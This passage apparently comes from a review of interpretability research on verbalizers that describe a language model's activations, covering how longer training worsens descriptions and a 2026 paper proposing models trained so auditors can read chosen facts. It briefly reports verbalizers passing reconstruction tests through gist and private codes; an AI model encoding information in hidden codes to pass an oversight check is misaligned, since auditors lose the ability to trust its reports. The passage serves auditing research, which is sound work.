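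They also found that longer training could make descriptions less useful. Results on all their tests improved during the first 100 rounds. After that, the descriptions became worse at identifying a book's period and at mentioning the method behind a mathematical answer, even as reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that such information may contribute little to rebuilding an activation, so other content gradually replaces it. If so, a tight length limit could worsen the problem by forcing the verbalizer to keep whatever helps the reconstructor most, which may not be what a person wants to know.

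*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) is more critical of rebuilding as a test, finding that models pass it by conveying the general gist of a text and by using private codes. It proposes training the model under study so that a simple formula can read chosen facts from its activations. People can then check a verbalizer's claims about those facts against the activations. In a small artificial setting, this raised the share of the chosen facts that an auditor could check from 37 to 100 percent, and it made chosen facts readable in Pythia-160M, a very small language model. But someone has to choose the facts in advance, whereas the NLA for Opus 4.6 was useful in the Russian case because it mentioned something nobody had thought to ask about.
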